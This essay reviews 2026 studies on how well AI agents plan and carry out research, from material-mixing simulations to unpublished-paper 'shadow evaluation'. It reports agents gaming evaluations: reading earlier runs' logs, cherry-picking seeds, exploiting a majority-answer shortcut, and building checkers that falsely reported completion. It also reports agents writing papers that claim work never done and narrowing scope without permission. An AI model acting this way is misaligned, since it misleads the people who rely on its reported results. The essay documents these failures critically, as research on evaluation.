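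A second test measures how well an agent uses a limited number of experiments. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material, using noisy measurements, and incurs a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. A good planner repeats a promising measurement before trusting it and stops when another experiment is unlikely to justify the penalty. Scoring only the material would miss differences in planning. When the agents could write their own analysis code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

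The worlds are simulations with ready-made instruments, so Albert's results don't show how well these models plan machine learning research, where the agent usually has to build the experiment as well. Evaluators also need to keep agents from reading the records of earlier runs. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from each other.

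## Giving agents an open goal instead of a specified task

How much planning an open goal requires depends on who chooses the problem, the measure of success, the method and the stopping point.

In the project on mislabelled customer messages, the company could tell an agent to raise accuracy on 5,000 checked messages by any method within two days. The agent would choose a method and decide whether to stop early. If the company asked how to keep the classifier accurate despite the wrong labels, the agent would also have to decide what evidence would answer the question. If the company asked only for better message sorting, the agent would also have to choose which problem to work on.

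Five studies from 2026 leave different decisions to the agents. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan) removes the new method from a published project and asks the agent to find one of its own. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) give teams of agents a training problem and a score to raise. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) asks agents to write follow-ups that scientists have proposed to their own papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) gives agents the question behind a paper not yet published.

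| | Problem | Measure of success | Method | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Evaluators choose | The original paper's metric, which the agent can compute | Agent chooses | Agent chooses, within 12 to 24 hours |
| Wen and colleagues | Researchers choose | A score the agent can request at any time | Agent chooses, from a starting direction in the main run | Varied between agents |
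| Chen and colleagues | Researchers choose | A score on three to five benchmarks after each attempt | Agent chooses | 48 hours, or earlier if progress levels off |
| Lee and colleagues | A scientist chooses | The scientist's written conditions, with no score along the way | Agent chooses, within a partly fixed protocol | Agent chooses, with up to five rounds of relaunching |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the unpublished paper choose | Agent decides what evidence is enough, and the authors review the result | Agent chooses | Agent chooses, within six days and a budget |

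People chose the problem in all five studies. The second column probably matters most for planning. An agent that gets a score for every attempt, as on most RE-Bench tasks, can find a good method by trial and error, while an agent without scores has to judge its own progress.

### A missing method and a known metric

Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 highlighted papers from 2025 conferences and chose five, which they divided into 39 sub-tasks. They removed each paper's own method but kept its data, evaluation scripts and earlier methods. The agent gets these along with a description of the goal and a results table with blanks for its own method. One task is to find a better way of splitting materials science text into tokens, and its sub-tasks include recognising named entities. Before using the tasks, the team put each paper's method back and confirmed that it roughly reproduced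 the published scores.

An agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied methods in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In its one successful run, on a task about explaining time-series models, it also beat the original paper's result. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All these models date from 2025.

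The scores provide little evidence about planning, because nearly three-quarters of the sub-tasks ended without a valid result, and a method that never produced one might have been good or bad. The failures that Garikaparthi and colleagues describe include overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which is a planning failure, and trouble coordinating parallel experiments, which is mostly an execution failure.

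### Nine agents on one training problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a much better result on a single problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls scalable oversight. The score is

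gap recovered = (new method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings and code. Their main test was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Within five days (800 agent-hours in total), they recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the study's authors had spent seven days on the same test and recovered 0.23.

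The two researchers were tuning four existing methods, though, while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison is good evidence that the agents went well beyond the existing methods, but it doesn't show how well the researchers would have done if they had also spent the week inventing methods. The agents never had access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to fit a method to one test, and Wen and colleagues caught agents cherry-picking random seeds.

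Some agents raised the score without addressing the problem. On a mathematics dataset, they found that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model's labels. The team therefore reserved mathematics and coding for checking whether methods transferred.

People supplied part of the planning too. In the main run, each agent received a different starting research direction. A second team of nine without these directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, because its agents soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training. But early trials suggested that prescribing the agents' workflow made results worse. These agents seem to have needed help varying their approaches, but not dividing the work into steps.

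Besides proposing directions, people chose the problem, the score, the models and the datasets, and removed patterns from the data that agents could have exploited. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, left this out when it described proposing directions as the "only meaningful role a human played" in the research. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint to become designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise. Their judgement of directions was not very reliable, since the agents succeeded with many that the researchers had expected to fail.

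The agents' methods transferred only partly. The best one also worked on the mathematics and coding datasets, while a second worked on mathematics but not on coding. The team then tried a different method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. That method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original test, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they left other ways of getting one untried. The score of 0.97 applies to two small models and one kind of data, though one failed transfer doesn't show that the methods are useless at scale.

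### Ten alignment failures and thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues published a broader study in August 2026. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The score combines several safety benchmarks. For each one, the team calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method closes. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. On three benchmarks, a method that closes 0.6 of each gap scores 0.6, while one that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores zero, although both have an ordinary average of 0.6. The evaluator also rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.

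The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the team did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. The study team, rather than the researchers, implemented the ideas, training the target model three times for each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

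Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing a result. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities or failed to score above zero. A researcher who saw that damage might have fixed the idea with a gentler training setting, as the agents could.

They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people supplied about four ideas per failure. If both groups' methods had the same average score and spread, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above that average, and the best of four about 1.0. The agents would usually win without having better ideas. The executors also differed, since the agents coded their own methods and the authors coded the human ones.

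Another experiment in the study measured the value of a human plan more directly. In 30 new runs, agents started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human directions didn't help either.

This suggests that the agents' planning deficit at the start of a run was small, but perhaps only because a bad start did so little harm. An agent could drop the human idea after a fair try and test many others. Chen and colleagues say the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help, because both groups read the same survey of earlier methods before starting. In the April study, different starting directions had helped considerably. The later agents used a newer model, shared a literature survey and worked on different problems, and any of these could explain the change.

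The study's records would also be useful for evaluating plans. Before each attempt, the agent wrote a short paper on its motivation, training objective, data and settings, and the system froze this text before any result arrived. A monitor rejected the attempt if the code differed materially from the text. The study therefore has around 150 written plans for each failure, each with a compliance check and a measured result. Experts could rate a sample of these plans without seeing the scores, to test whether the ratings predict the results. This test would cover far more plans than the 43 that Si and colleagues' researchers carried out.

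### Follow-up papers that nobody has written

Lee and colleagues had agents work under the conditions a scientist would, instead of giving them a running score. Ten scientists, nearly all from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and must produce a new paper with code and logs.

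Some directions are to develop a better method, but about half are exploratory. One exploratory direction is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find where a theory of laser-driven plasma stops matching simulations, and which of its assumptions fails first. The agent has to decide what experiment would answer each question.

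Because there is no reference answer, each scientist stated the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into a task description and a rubric, and the scientists made 112 edits. A submission must make claims that match the records (*integrity*), include all the files the task specifies (*completeness*), and meet the scientist's standard (*sufficiency*). GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times. An item passed if at least three of the four judgements passed it, and a submission was valid only if every item passed.

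None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. The table gives results for five of the agents, with 15 submissions each.

| Agent | Integrity items passed (%) | Other items passed (%) | Submissions passing every integrity item | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 | 0 |
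| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |

Like the near-zero joint scores on EXP-Bench, the zeros partly reflect the all-or-nothing rule. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items in a test, Astra met the scientist's standard in four of its 15 submissions. A submission can also fail because of a missing log, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record.

The integrity failures, found in 114 submissions, are harder to excuse. In 90 of these the paper and its code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of these failures may be careless mistakes rather than inventions, but either way the result is unusable until someone checks it.

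The agents had less planning to do than a fully open goal would require. They could read all the conditions in advance, and some task descriptions fix much of the experimental design. In the task of building a new model of forces between atoms, the agent must train on 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the data, with ten random samples at each size. The description also defines a substantial improvement as matching the older method's accuracy with half the data. A planner would normally make these choices. The agent still had to invent the new method, but Lee and colleagues say the difficulty is meant to be in carrying out the research direction.

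In 58 of the 64 runs whose logs were reviewed to find out what went wrong, the agent accepted its own work after an inadequate check. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of function at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one size. The agent then built a checker from the program's schedule instead of from the plan, and the checker reported that all 41 test runs were complete. This was an execution failure, since the plan included the four missing test runs.

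In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and documented the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the old one on all three new materials, but still went on to write the paper. This is closer to a planning failure, because the agent chose to stop looking for a better method. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission.

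The scientists read anonymous papers from three of the agents, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its direction. It agreed with only 64% of their comments on scientific quality and impact that the rubrics covered. Astra also judged its own papers and came first. The scientists read none of Astra's papers, so their comments can't be used to check whether it favoured itself.

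### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues left the most up to the agent. In July 2026 they introduced "shadow evaluation", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result. The agent can't have read the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first is about whether researchers can describe a language model's persona as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights. The second is about how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because its new data differs from the old. The detector has to work without the correct answers for the new data, and it should ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy.

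The questions contained no hints about promising approaches, but the agents got some guidance. For the persona question, the assignment required a way of changing behaviour, evidence on whether the traits combine independently, and a test on behaviour that the agent had not directly trained.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had five days, internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model fees. Each could also delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline to six days and to ask for clearer writing.

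The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers.

| Review score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
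| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The reviewer of the persona paper objected to its hand-picked traits and its circular measure. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of that trait. In the other run, the agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

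The researchers did find some value in the agents' work. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The persona agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly, and the agent's reviewer considered this result significant.

### Planning, execution and instruction-following

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the logs. The last two columns of the table sort them by planning versus execution, a distinction the study doesn't use.

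| Failure | Example | Main kind | Why the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable answer needs | Both agents relied on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets | Planning | The TabPFN agent also drew too strong a conclusion from its results, which is a mistake in analysis |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | The agents answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims | Planning | Some of the study's co-authors blame faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea |
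| Ineffective backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never changed course in the roughly 110 hours left before the first deadline | Planning | The assignment required a paper, which may have pushed the agent towards writing up a negative result |
| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent | Planning and execution | Dividing up a budget is planning, but losing track of the clock is a failure to carry the plan out |
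| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its paid review | Instruction-following | The agents also ignored the rules on exploration, which harmed their choice of method |

The persona agent's exploration is the hardest case to classify. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, as its instructions encouraged, but after about five hours, when the first method had given some positive results, it dropped the other two. The plan was sensible. The failure could count as bad planning, because the agent made a poor decision when results arrived, or as poor plan compliance, or as a breach of the instructions.

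The scaffold may also have contributed to the failures. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the run with more restarts didn't fail differently from the other.

None of the five is a failure to write code or run experiments. But execution also includes reporting the results, which the agents did badly. Both reviewers found the papers hard to follow, and the main text of the persona paper had no graphs of its results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

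A repeat of the TabPFN run with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had most of the same problems. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it began to scale up its best candidate. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

Two papers are a very small sample. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both would fail one time in four. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they could compare the papers with their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that rapid AI self-improvement is near. The details of the reviews make it unlikely that bias explains the rejections, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either. But no human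 team attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to the deadline.

### What an open goal adds and loses

An open goal tests whether an agent can find a plan and replace it if it fails. Grading the plans before the agent carried them out would have missed most of what went wrong in the two paper-writing runs, because the initial hypotheses were good. One of the original authors observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

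The drawback of an open goal is that the final score again mixes planning with execution. Kirgis and colleagues could separate the two only by reading the logs, and even then they disagreed about the causes.

Results from one model suggest that giving an agent a measure of success makes a large difference. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 received a score after each attempt and beat every human idea. Without a score, it wrote two papers that reviewers rejected, and none of its 15 follow-ups for Lee and colleagues passed the integrity test. The studies also differ in scaffolds, subjects and number of attempts, so the missing score may not fully explain the weaker results.

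An evaluator could use the TabPFN question to test directly whether agents' main weakness is judging their own progress or inventing and coding methods. The evaluator would prepare hidden datasets with harmful and harmless changes, then let one group of agents check how often their detector was right while another group worked without this feedback. If only the first group found a good detector, the main weakness would be judging progress.

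Shadow evaluation also makes a planning deficit easy to measure, because the paper's authors have already carried out a plan. A second agent could receive that plan, without the results, and work under the same limits. If the authors rejected that agent's paper too, the evaluator would have good reason to look for the problem in the execution or the deadline.
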